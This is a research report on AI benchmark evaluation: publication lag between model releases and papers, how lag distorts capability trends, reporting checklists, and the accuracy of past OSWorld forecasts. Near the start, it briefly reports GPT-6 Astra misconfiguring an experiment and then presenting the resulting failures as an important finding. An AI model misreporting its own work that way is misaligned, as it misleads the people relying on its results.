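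In November, Epoch published results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

Epoch's test covers judgement and taste, which are hard to assess from the final state of a computer. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but the graph it designed was too cluttered to communicate its point. An Epoch designer made a simple chart from the same request.

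Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general, and many jobs involve more routine work than Epoch's. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but the average score then leaves out some of the progress.

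## How far published results trail model releases

Results on language models often appear after newer models have replaced the ones tested. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) found that the newest model in a typical evaluation was 474 days old when the evaluation was published. On a benchmark where scores rise as fast as they have on OSWorld, a year-old score of 50 percent corresponds to about 83 percent now. If the delay grows over time, plotting scores by publication date makes progress look slower than it was. Papers on agent benchmarks probably come out faster than average, but even their headline figures went out of date within months.

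### Four delays between a model and its readers

Publication lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a paper that reports its score. Researchers first have to get access to the model and run the test. They then analyse the results and write a preprint, which they post online before peer review. Review and editing further delay the journal or conference version. Other people may cite the result months or years later. If these four stages took 2, 3, 7 and 12 months, the model would be two years old when the citation appeared.

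Koh and colleagues tested the November 2023 preview of GPT-4V on VisualWebArena and posted their preprint in January 2024, less than three months after the model's release. The conference version did not appear until August, when the preview was nine months old and GPT-4o had been out for three months.

The August paper included GPT-4o's success rate of 19.8 percent, which had appeared within weeks of the model's release. But Koh and colleagues put it in an appendix and left 16.4 percent in the introduction as the best success rate.

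The best score in the OSWorld paper was out of date by the time of its conference in December 2024. Xie and colleagues posted the preprint that April, with a best score of 12.24 percent. They later added GPT-4o, which did no better, so they had no reason to change the figure. In October, Anthropic announced 22.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the abstract on the conference page still gave 12.24 percent as the best result.

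That figure was correct for the paper's own experiments, and Claude's score was partly due to a higher step limit. But the abstract could easily mislead someone who wanted to know how good agents were. OpenAI reported 38.1 percent in January 2025, so anyone who cited the abstract after that was giving about a third of the best score. Neither the OSWorld abstract nor the VisualWebArena abstract names a model, so it is hard for readers to notice that the systems are old.

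### How far tested models are behind the frontier

The largest audit of this problem, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), measures the lag in capability instead of time. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a research catalogue, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

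To compare the models, Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of passing a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models took partly different tests. Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

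Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 11.2 points higher than Gemini 1.0 Pro. The index agrees closely with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers (correlation 0.93 across 53 models). But the index measures general ability, so it can underrate a model that specialises in one field.

For each paper, the gap is

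*G* = *C*<sub>frontier</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>tested</sub>,

where *t* is the date of the test, *C*<sub>frontier</sub>(*t*) is the highest index score of any model publicly available on that date, and *C*<sub>tested</sub> is the score of the strongest model in the paper.

Among the 12,668 papers whose models had an index score, the median gap between the strongest model tested and the frontier model was 10.45 points, slightly less than the step from Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap was equivalent to about ten months of progress. In 17 percent of papers, the strongest model tested was the frontier model.

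The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.75 to 4.45. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for 2025 and later. The 2024 median was probably low because GPT-4, the most common model in that year's papers, was still close to the frontier when many researchers tested it.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions about when the tests took place. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a test date. For the other papers, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

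| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth in the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and had an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This is close to the result for an assumed delay of 365 days. Many researchers may have run their tests about a year before publication rather than six months before, or those who record the date may be more likely to choose recent models. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

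A paper with a small gap on the test date can still be out of date when it appears. The first row of the table matters most to readers because it compares nearly all the tested models with the frontier on the day of publication. The median gap of 14.84 points corresponds to about 14 months of progress.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. For their main model, 1,897 papers gave only the name "ChatGPT", with no version. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. In the 189 papers where they could check this assumption because the full text named the model, it made the gap too large in 119 cases and never too small. If every unspecified "ChatGPT" had been the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap for all papers would fall to 2.21 points. Excluding every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" gives a median of 7.49 points. Counting only the strongest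 model in each paper makes the gap smaller.

The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. The median gap stayed positive under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and when they replaced Epoch's index with either of two other scales.

The audit found a median gap of 2.91 points for preprints and 12.63 for journal articles. It has no separate category for agent benchmarks, but research on agents usually appears first as preprints, so the overall median probably overstates how far this research trails the frontier.

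### How old the models are

Gabashvili examined 1,845 publications from January 2023 to 28 November 2026, 88 percent of which are journal articles. For each one, she counted the days from the release of the newest model evaluated to the publication's first appearance online. The median was 474 days, or 15.6 months.

| Year | Publications | Median age (days) | Median for preprints (days) | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth (days) | Successor already released (%) |
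|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 142 | 365 | 68.9 |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 226 | 654 | 90.4 |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 307 | 996 | 91.9 |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 | 228 | 1,295 | 97.0 |

The median model age more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 and then fell slightly. Part of the early rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and a paper published in 2023 could not have tested a two-year-old version. The way Gabashvili found papers also changed. Nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers came from earlier reviews, while nearly all the 2026 papers came from new searches. The sample is also mostly about health, and its 1,426 health-related publications had a median model age of 14.2 months, the same as Kim and colleagues found in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

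Gabashvili defines a successor as a later release from the same developer or model line. The share of papers published after the tested model already had a successor kept rising in 2026, although the median model age fell. In a tenth of the 2026 papers, the newest model tested was at least three and a half years old.

Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could divide the model's age into two periods:

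age at publication = age when the journal received the paper + time from receipt to publication.

The median was 299 days for the first period and 137 days for the second. Of the articles that appeared after a successor model's release, 80.6 percent had also reached the journal after that release. The first period includes choosing a model, running the study, writing it up and any earlier rejections, but the dates don't show how long each took.

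Preprints avoid the second period, and they also seem to start with newer models. After adjusting for the year and how she found the papers, Gabashvili estimated that models were 109 days younger (95 percent confidence interval, 66 to 152) when authors posted a preprint than when a journal received a manuscript. But she compared different papers, not two versions of the same ones, and the difference was no longer significant after she adjusted for more factors, including which language model the researchers had tested.

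### A benchmark for the growth in lag

Some of the growth in lag is automatic, because a model that researchers keep testing gets older every quarter if its developer releases no new version. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, tried to separate this effect from changes in what researchers choose to test.

Researchers collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. A program searched the titles and abstracts for model names. For 5,775 records, it could calculate the lag, in quarters, from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026.

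Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared this rise with a counterfactual in which the mix of models stayed as it was in 2023. For quarter *t*, the counterfactual lag is

*L̃*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *w*<sub>*f*</sub> *ℓ*<sub>*ft*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*f*</sub> is the share of papers in 2023 whose newest model came from family *f*, and *ℓ*<sub>*ft*</sub> is the average lag of papers on that family in quarter *t*. The shares are rescaled to add up to 1 when some families are missing from a quarter.

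The counterfactual lag reached 10.92 quarters. On average, it grew by 0.753 quarters per quarter, while the actual lag grew by 0.329. The switch to newer models therefore offset

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56 percent

of the growth, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 to 65 percent. Offsetting all of it would have kept the lag constant. The comparison sets a low bar, however. In early 2023 a single model family accounted for 72 percent of all mentions, so the counterfactual is close to a world in which most researchers never moved on from it.

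The study also found that randomised trials tested older models than other kinds of research, by a median of 4.6 quarters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the length of the trials. Trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other research on such families, but 62 percent of all trials tested a discontinued family.

The evidence for that argument is weak. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years would appear among the discontinued families because it was slow. If a paper named only "GPT-4", the researchers assumed it used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, which hides most of the delay for families that were still getting updates. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of such families.

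Because of this generous assumption, the average lag could be longer than the study reports. The program also missed models that papers named only in the main text, and PubMed covers little of the computer science literature where agent benchmarks appear.

The continued rise in this study is compatible with the slight fall in Gabashvili's median for 2026, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a mean. A growing number of papers on very old models raises the mean even if the typical paper's lag stays about the same.

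### Old results can still be right

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge a limit of any such audit: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A result can be a sound measurement of an old model. GPT-4V's 16.4 percent on VisualWebArena is as accurate now as it was in January 2024, and the comparison with GPT-4o in the same agent program is still useful after a third model comes out. Researchers also need old models to replicate earlier work. For this reason, Gabashvili warns against judging a paper's quality by the age of its model.

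Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that outdated models explain negative results. If outdated models were the cause, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The gap to the frontier was 0.3 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 points smaller to 0.2 points larger. The audit didn't repeat any of the experiments, so it doesn't show that the negative results would hold for newer models.

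Whether a conclusion still holds after newer models are released depends on what it is about. A researcher who tested only GPT-4V on OSWorld in mid-2024 would have been right to apply the conclusion to GPT-4o, which did no better. But concluding that agents in general can't use a desktop would have been wrong even then, and much more so by 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts (95 percent confidence interval: 47.3 to 57.9 percent) state their findings about AI or language models as a whole rather than about the models tested. They give the hypothetical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news report could shorten this to a failure of AI, and doctors who read it could not tell which model had failed.

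### What the delay does to a trend

The effect of a delay on a single score is easiest to calculate in log-odds. On OSWorld, the best score rose by about 1.6 units a year from 2024 to 2026. If a score *p* is *τ* years old and the log-odds rise by *r* a year, the corresponding score today is

*p*<sub>now</sub> = *p*e<sup>*rτ*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*e<sup>*rτ*</sup>).

Over one year, the odds of success are multiplied by e<sup>1.6</sup>, or about 4.95. A year-old score of 50 percent, which is even odds, would become odds of about 5 to 1, or a success rate of 83 percent. The table gives results for other scores and delays, including Gabashvili's median of 474 days.

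| Published score (%) | After 3 months (%) | After 6 months (%) | After 1 year (%) | After 474 days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 36 | 55 | 67 |
| 50 | 60 | 69 | 83 | 89 |
| 80 | 86 | 90 | 95 | 97 |

This correction is rough. Starting from 12.24 percent in April 2024, it gives 24 percent for October 2024 and 32 percent for January 2025, compared with best announced scores of 22.0 and 38.1 percent. It also does not account for tasks that no agent can pass because of errors in the benchmark, so it becomes unreliable near 100 percent. The result depends on the assumed pace of progress. At 0.5 units a year, roughly the rate from GPT-4V to GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, a score of 50 percent would rise to only 62 percent after a year.

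A constant delay makes every score out of date but doesn't change the slope of the trend, which changes only when the delay does. If every result appears exactly a year late, a graph by publication date has the right shape but is shifted by a year.

Suppose that two models come out 12 months apart and the second is 1.6 units better. If the first paper appears 6 months after its model and the second 9 months after its own, the papers are 15 months apart. Plotting them by publication date gives

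1.6 × 12 / 15 = 1.28 units a year,

which understates the pace by a fifth. More generally, if the lag grows by *g* months for every month of publication time, the apparent pace is *r*(1 − *g*). In this example the lag grows by 3 months in 15, so *g* is 0.2.

The growth in lag that Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured, 0.329 quarters per quarter, would make an actual pace of 1.6 units a year look like 1.07, an understatement of about a third. A shrinking lag has the opposite effect. Gabashvili's median lag fell by 26 days from 2025 to 2026, which would make the pace look about 7 percent too fast.

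Both calculations apply to a trend through typical papers. A graph of the best score so far is less sensitive because it depends only on the earliest report of each leading model.

Dating results by publication can also assign the same date to different generations of models. The conference version of VisualWebArena reports results for GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which were released about six months apart. A chart that used the paper's date would place both results in August 2024, making the improvement between them look instantaneous.

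### Ways to reduce the distortion

Plotting scores by the model's release date removes the publication delay from the trend. This works well when the agent program stays the same, as in Koh and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, but it misdates scores that depend on later improvements to the program. GPT-4o reached 27.0 percent on OSWorld only in 2025, with the help of the grounding model Jedi. A graph by release date would put that score in May 2024, when nobody could have achieved it. For a whole system, it is better to use the date when its developers first demonstrated the score.

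Plotting results by model release date also leaves out models that nobody has tested yet, so the most recent part of any such graph contains only the models that somebody tested quickly.

If papers stated the test date, readers could tell whether a lag came from slow publication or from the use of an old model. Gabashvili recommends reporting the date of the last evaluation. The date is also useful when agents are tested on live websites, because those sites change.

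The test settings matter as much as the date. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In their example, nine downgrades, such as a weaker agent program, no reasoning and no tools, reduce the score to 9.9 percent. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements, and each of those also involves an older model, so the final figure is illustrative. But small losses compound quickly, and nine settings that each preserved 90 percent of the score would together leave only 39 percent of it.

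Few papers report a model's reasoning and tool settings. Of the full texts on reasoning models, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was on. Of those on models that can use tools, 5.6 percent stated whether the model had access to any.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill these gaps. Its items include the exact model version, the test dates, the reasoning setting, the tools, the agent program, the prompts and the number of runs. They suggest that journals reject without review any paper that omits one of three core items: the version, the reasoning setting where there is one, and a statement of whether the results concern frontier models or models at some other level. They estimate that the core items would take about two sentences to report. The test date isn't a core item, although a companion document makes it a condition for review. Gringras and Salahshoor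 haven't yet reconciled this difference.

The core items would leave out much of what affects scores on agent benchmarks. The agent program, the step limit and the screen format can each change a score more than a new model does. The checklist has an item for the agent program, but no item's title mentions the step limit or the screen format.

A checklist also works only if journals enforce it. Reporting guidelines for medical trials of AI already require the model version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version, or an equivalent detail such as the access date, in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. Their program read only titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may have given the version in the main text.

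Testers can reduce this delay with living leaderboards, which they update as new models come out. XLANG Lab's official OSWorld results also use common settings, so they allow fairer comparisons than scores from separate papers. But somebody has to pay for the tests and keep the tasks working. One run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800, or $72 per task. Important models can still be missing, as GPT-5.4 was from the official OSWorld results. When maintainers repair tasks, they also have to label the versions clearly, or the trend will mix results from two different tests.

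Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code that collects and analyses the records for their literature review, so anyone can repeat it as new papers appear. Gringras and Salahshoor offer an online tool that estimates how far behind the frontier the models in a given paper were.

Developers' launch-day scores have no publication lag, but each company chooses its own settings and which results to publish. Anthropic's own OSWorld score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the official one by 0.35 units of log-odds, or less than three months of progress at 1.6 units a year. A year-old independent score would be a much worse guide to what current agents can do. Official results are more useful for measuring the pace of progress, even when they arrive later, because a change in a company's settings can look like an improvement in its model.

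## Forecasts of computer-use scores and what happened

Extending the trend between GPT-4V's and GPT-4o's OSWorld scores gives about 8 percent for the end of 2025, when the best score was 72.6 percent. Forecasts made a few months after those results, when developers had begun training models to use computers, were much closer. The median answer in a survey that closed in January 2025 was about 13 points too low, and a scenario from April 2025 was about 4 points too high for August 2025.

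### What an observer could have foreseen in June 2024

In June 2024, the simplest forecast of OSWorld scores was a straight line through the results of two OpenAI models released about six months apart. With a screenshot and accessibility tree, GPT-4V scored 12.17 percent and GPT-4o scored 11.21 percent. Extending that line gives about 8 percent for the end of 2025 and 7 percent for August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent. With set-of-marks, GPT-4o scored so far below GPT-4V that the line reaches zero in about September 2024.

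VisualWebArena looked more promising. Extrapolating from the gain of 3.4 points in six months gives a score of about 28 percent for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. An agent built on GPT-5 later scored 52.9 percent, though it also had a better agent program.

An optimistic forecast would have had OSWorld scores soon start rising as fast as VisualWebArena scores had, by about 0.45 units of log-odds a year. From OSWorld's best score of 12.24 percent, that rate gives 22 percent for the end of 2025 and 27 percent for August 2026. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.9 units a year, gives only 37 and 50 percent.

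Earlier results would have helped forecasters a little. On VisualWebArena with text alone, GPT-3.5 completed 2.2 percent of the tasks and GPT-4 completed 7.25 percent, a gain of about 1.25 log-odds units. This was five times the gain from GPT-4V to GPT-4o, so a new generation of models could bring a much larger improvement. Studies of failed runs also showed where models could improve, since GPT-4V often planned correctly and then clicked in the wrong place. But an observer could not have predicted from either kind of evidence when a large gain would come.

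The first strong evidence came in October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0 percent. Extending a straight line from 12.24 percent in April through that score gives a forecast for the end of 2025 of 44 percent if the line is drawn in percentage points, or 58 percent if it is drawn in log-odds. Both are still too low, but adding this one result closed most of the gap between a simple forecast and the actual score.

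### A survey and two forecasting platforms

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, that asked respondents to forecast the best OSWorld score by 31 December 2025. Respondents were told that people scored 72.4 percent and that the best agent, a program called OSCAR running on GPT-4o, scored 24.5 percent.

The median forecast for OSWorld was 60 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcome as 72.6 percent, so the forecast was 12.6 points too low. Epoch had first put the outcome at 66.3 percent, which would halve the error. The 72.6 percent figure matches Agent S3's official result on the repaired version of OSWorld, but the respondents were forecasting scores on the original.

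The forecast date was also about five months too late. A commenter on Manifold, a prediction market, pointed out that CoAct-1, an agent that can run code as well as use the graphical interface, had reached 60.76 percent in August 2025.

A rise from 24.5 to 60 percent is about 1.5 units of log-odds, close to the average pace of 1.6 units a year on OSWorld from 2024 to 2026. The respondents therefore forecast roughly the right long-run pace, but scores rose faster in 2025, by 2.1 units.

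Among respondents who explained their answers, those with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that more time and effort would solve. Those with low forecasts tended to think it required multimodal skills, which language models often lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The argument did fit GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which were weak at grounding, but developers greatly reduced that weakness within a year.

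Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. For OSWorld, 85.8 percent of the 127 valid ranges contained it, so the respondents as a group were, if anything, slightly too cautious. Epoch doesn't say whether it calculated this share before or after revising the outcome.

Two forecasting platforms asked *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* One version of the market on Manifold closed in February 2025, after OpenAI had announced a score of 38.1 percent for its Computer-Using Agent. Traders gave scores between 80 and 90 percent a 24 percent chance, scores between 70 and 80 a 21 percent chance, and scores between 60 and 70 an 18 percent chance. The median of these estimates is in the low to mid 70s, close to the outcome, but few people took part.

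On Metaculus, the median forecast in June 2025 was 72.3 percent, 0.3 points below the outcome. It came from 11 forecasters, whose combined estimate gave a 50 percent chance of a score between 62.9 and 82.3 percent, so the small error was partly luck.

### AI 2027

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might exceed human abilities within a few years, on 3 April 2025. In footnotes, it forecasts that agents would score 65 percent on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38 percent for OpenAI's Operator, and 80 percent in early 2026.

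Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they based their forecasts up to the end of 2026 largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They don't show a calculation for OSWorld, but a simple one gives almost the same score as their forecast. A straight line in log-odds through 12.24 percent in April 2024 and 38.1 percent in January 2025 reaches 66 percent at the end of August 2025, while a straight line in percentage points reaches only 58 percent.

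The accuracy of the first forecast depends on what "mid-2025" means. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a blog post from mid-July, found a best score of 45.2 percent, almost 20 points below the forecast. Its author suggested that the early milestones might take twice as long as predicted, which would delay self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August.

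By then CoAct-1 had reached 60.76 percent, so the forecast was 4.2 points too high. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post from October 2025, reports about 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and 70 percent for Agent S3 with GPT-5 on 3 October. The forecast was therefore about a month early, and the post concludes that progress was weeks rather than months behind the scenario.

The two posts appeared less than three months apart and reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same forecast. OSWorld scores jumped when new models and agent programs came out, and the July post appeared just before several of these jumps. Scores were rising so fast that they could change a lot between one post and the next.

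Commenters on the October post objected that the later scores came from the repaired benchmark. One put the best score on the original version at about 55.6 percent, which would make the forecast more than 9 points too high even in October. But while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28 to about 36 percent after the repairs, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent did worse.

The second forecast, 80 percent in early 2026, was almost exactly right. If "early 2026" ended in April, as the co-author's definition of "mid-2025" implies, Holo3 reached 80.4 percent just in time. GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0 percent earlier that year, so the forecast was about 5 points too high if the phrase meant February or March.

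OSWorld scores kept closer to the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario than AI progress in general did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OSWorld scores took six months to pass a level that the scenario had expected after five, or about 82 percent of the predicted pace.

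### Forecasting through a measure of general ability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) contains the most systematic forecasts of agent scores. It mentions OSWorld but only forecasts scores on three other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which covers fixing software bugs; Cybench, which covers cybersecurity competition problems; and RE-Bench, which covers machine learning research.

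Their method first predicts a model's general ability and then uses that to predict its benchmark score:

1. Choose an input *x* that is known for many models, either the release date or the amount of computation used in training.
2. Find the frontier models. If *x* is the release date, these are the models that no earlier model had outperformed.
3. Fit a straight line from *x* to a measure of general ability *z* for the frontier models: *z* = *ax* + *b*.
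4. Fit an S-shaped curve from general ability to the benchmark score *y*, using all the models: *y* = σ(*cz* + *d*), where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>).
5. Put a future value of *x* into the line, and put the resulting *z* into the curve.

The two measures of general ability were the model's Elo rating, which Chatbot Arena calculates from people's preferences, and PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on a group of benchmarks. Pairing each of the two inputs with each measure gives four such methods. Two simpler methods skip the third step and fit the curve directly to the date or the computation.

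When *x* is the date, combining the two equations gives

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *acx* + *bc* + *d*.

The log-odds of the score therefore rise linearly over time, as in the simple extrapolations for OSWorld. The extra step allows the forecast to use more data, because many models with no score on the agent benchmark have an Elo rating and can help estimate how fast general ability is rising.

To check the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of frontier models in the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

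| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date to predict PC-1, then PC-1 to predict benchmark scores. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which replaced PC-1 with Elo, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating but many lacked the scores needed to calculate PC-1. The check was fairly weak evidence that the method could forecast agents' scores a year ahead, because some test periods were as short as two months and the six benchmarks covered question answering, mathematics and following instructions, not agent tasks.

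Pimpale and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. The lower one assumed a simple agent program, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The higher one also used results from the best public programs, with which the same model reached 62.2 percent. The table compares the higher forecasts for January 2026 with Epoch AI's results for the end of 2025. For RE-Bench, where a score of 1 represents a human expert, they made only the lower forecast.

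| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high | About 3 months too early |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low | About 6 months too late |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low | About a year too late |

The timing for the first two benchmarks is approximate, based on when the forecast curve would have reached the actual score. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

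The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method didn't account for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. That may explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than they expected.

The method would not have improved a forecast of OSWorld scores made in June 2024. With only GPT-4V and GPT-4o to fit, the curve in the fourth step would not have sloped upward, because GPT-4o, the newer model, scored no higher than GPT-4V.

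### The OSWorld forecasts compared

In the table, a negative error means that the forecast was too low. The first two rows are the hypothetical extrapolations from June 2024.

| Forecast | Made in | Best score known (%) | Method | Prediction (%) | Outcome (%) | Error (points) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V to GPT-4o on OSWorld | June 2024 | 12.24 | Line in points | 8, end of 2025 | 72.6 | −64 | Line never rises |
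| VisualWebArena's pace | June 2024 | 12.24 | Line in log-odds | 22, end of 2025 | 72.6 | −51 | 14 months too late |
| Survey | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 24.5 | Median of 352 answers | 60, end of 2025 | 72.6 | −12.6 | 5 months too late |
| Manifold | February 2025 | 38.1 | Betting | Low to mid 70s, end of 2025 | 72.6 | About 0 | About right |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 38.1 | Trends and judgement | 65, end of August 2025 | 60.8 | +4.2 | 1 month too early |
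| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 38.1 | Trends and judgement | 80, end of April 2026 | 80.4 | −0.4 | About right |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | At least 38.1 | Median of 11 forecasts | 72.3, end of 2025 | 72.6 | −0.3 | About right |

Forecasts improved most between June 2024 and the survey, when forecasters first saw scores above 20 percent. After OpenAI's score of 38.1 percent in January 2025, the errors were small and no longer all in the same direction. The later forecasts were also easier because they covered shorter periods.

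### Whether almost everyone underestimated computer use

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

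The survey result for OSWorld fits this pattern, and the extrapolations from June 2024 fit it even better. But the other OSWorld forecasts were about right or slightly too high, and the survey's error was small compared with some of Todd's examples. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

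Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both apply to OSWorld. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. For OSWorld, the old trend was the flat line from GPT-4V to GPT-4o, and giving it any weight would have made a forecast too low. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. In October 2024, a line in percentage points gave a forecast of 44 percent and a line in log-odds gave 58 percent, and the same mistake accounts for the difference.

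The difference between OSWorld and Todd's examples is probably due in part to who made the forecasts. The survey's respondents found it mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. Todd's forecast for a year later was much lower, but still higher than most on his panel. Superforecasters and the general public, whose forecasts Todd found least accurate, might have underestimated computer use by much more than the survey's respondents did.
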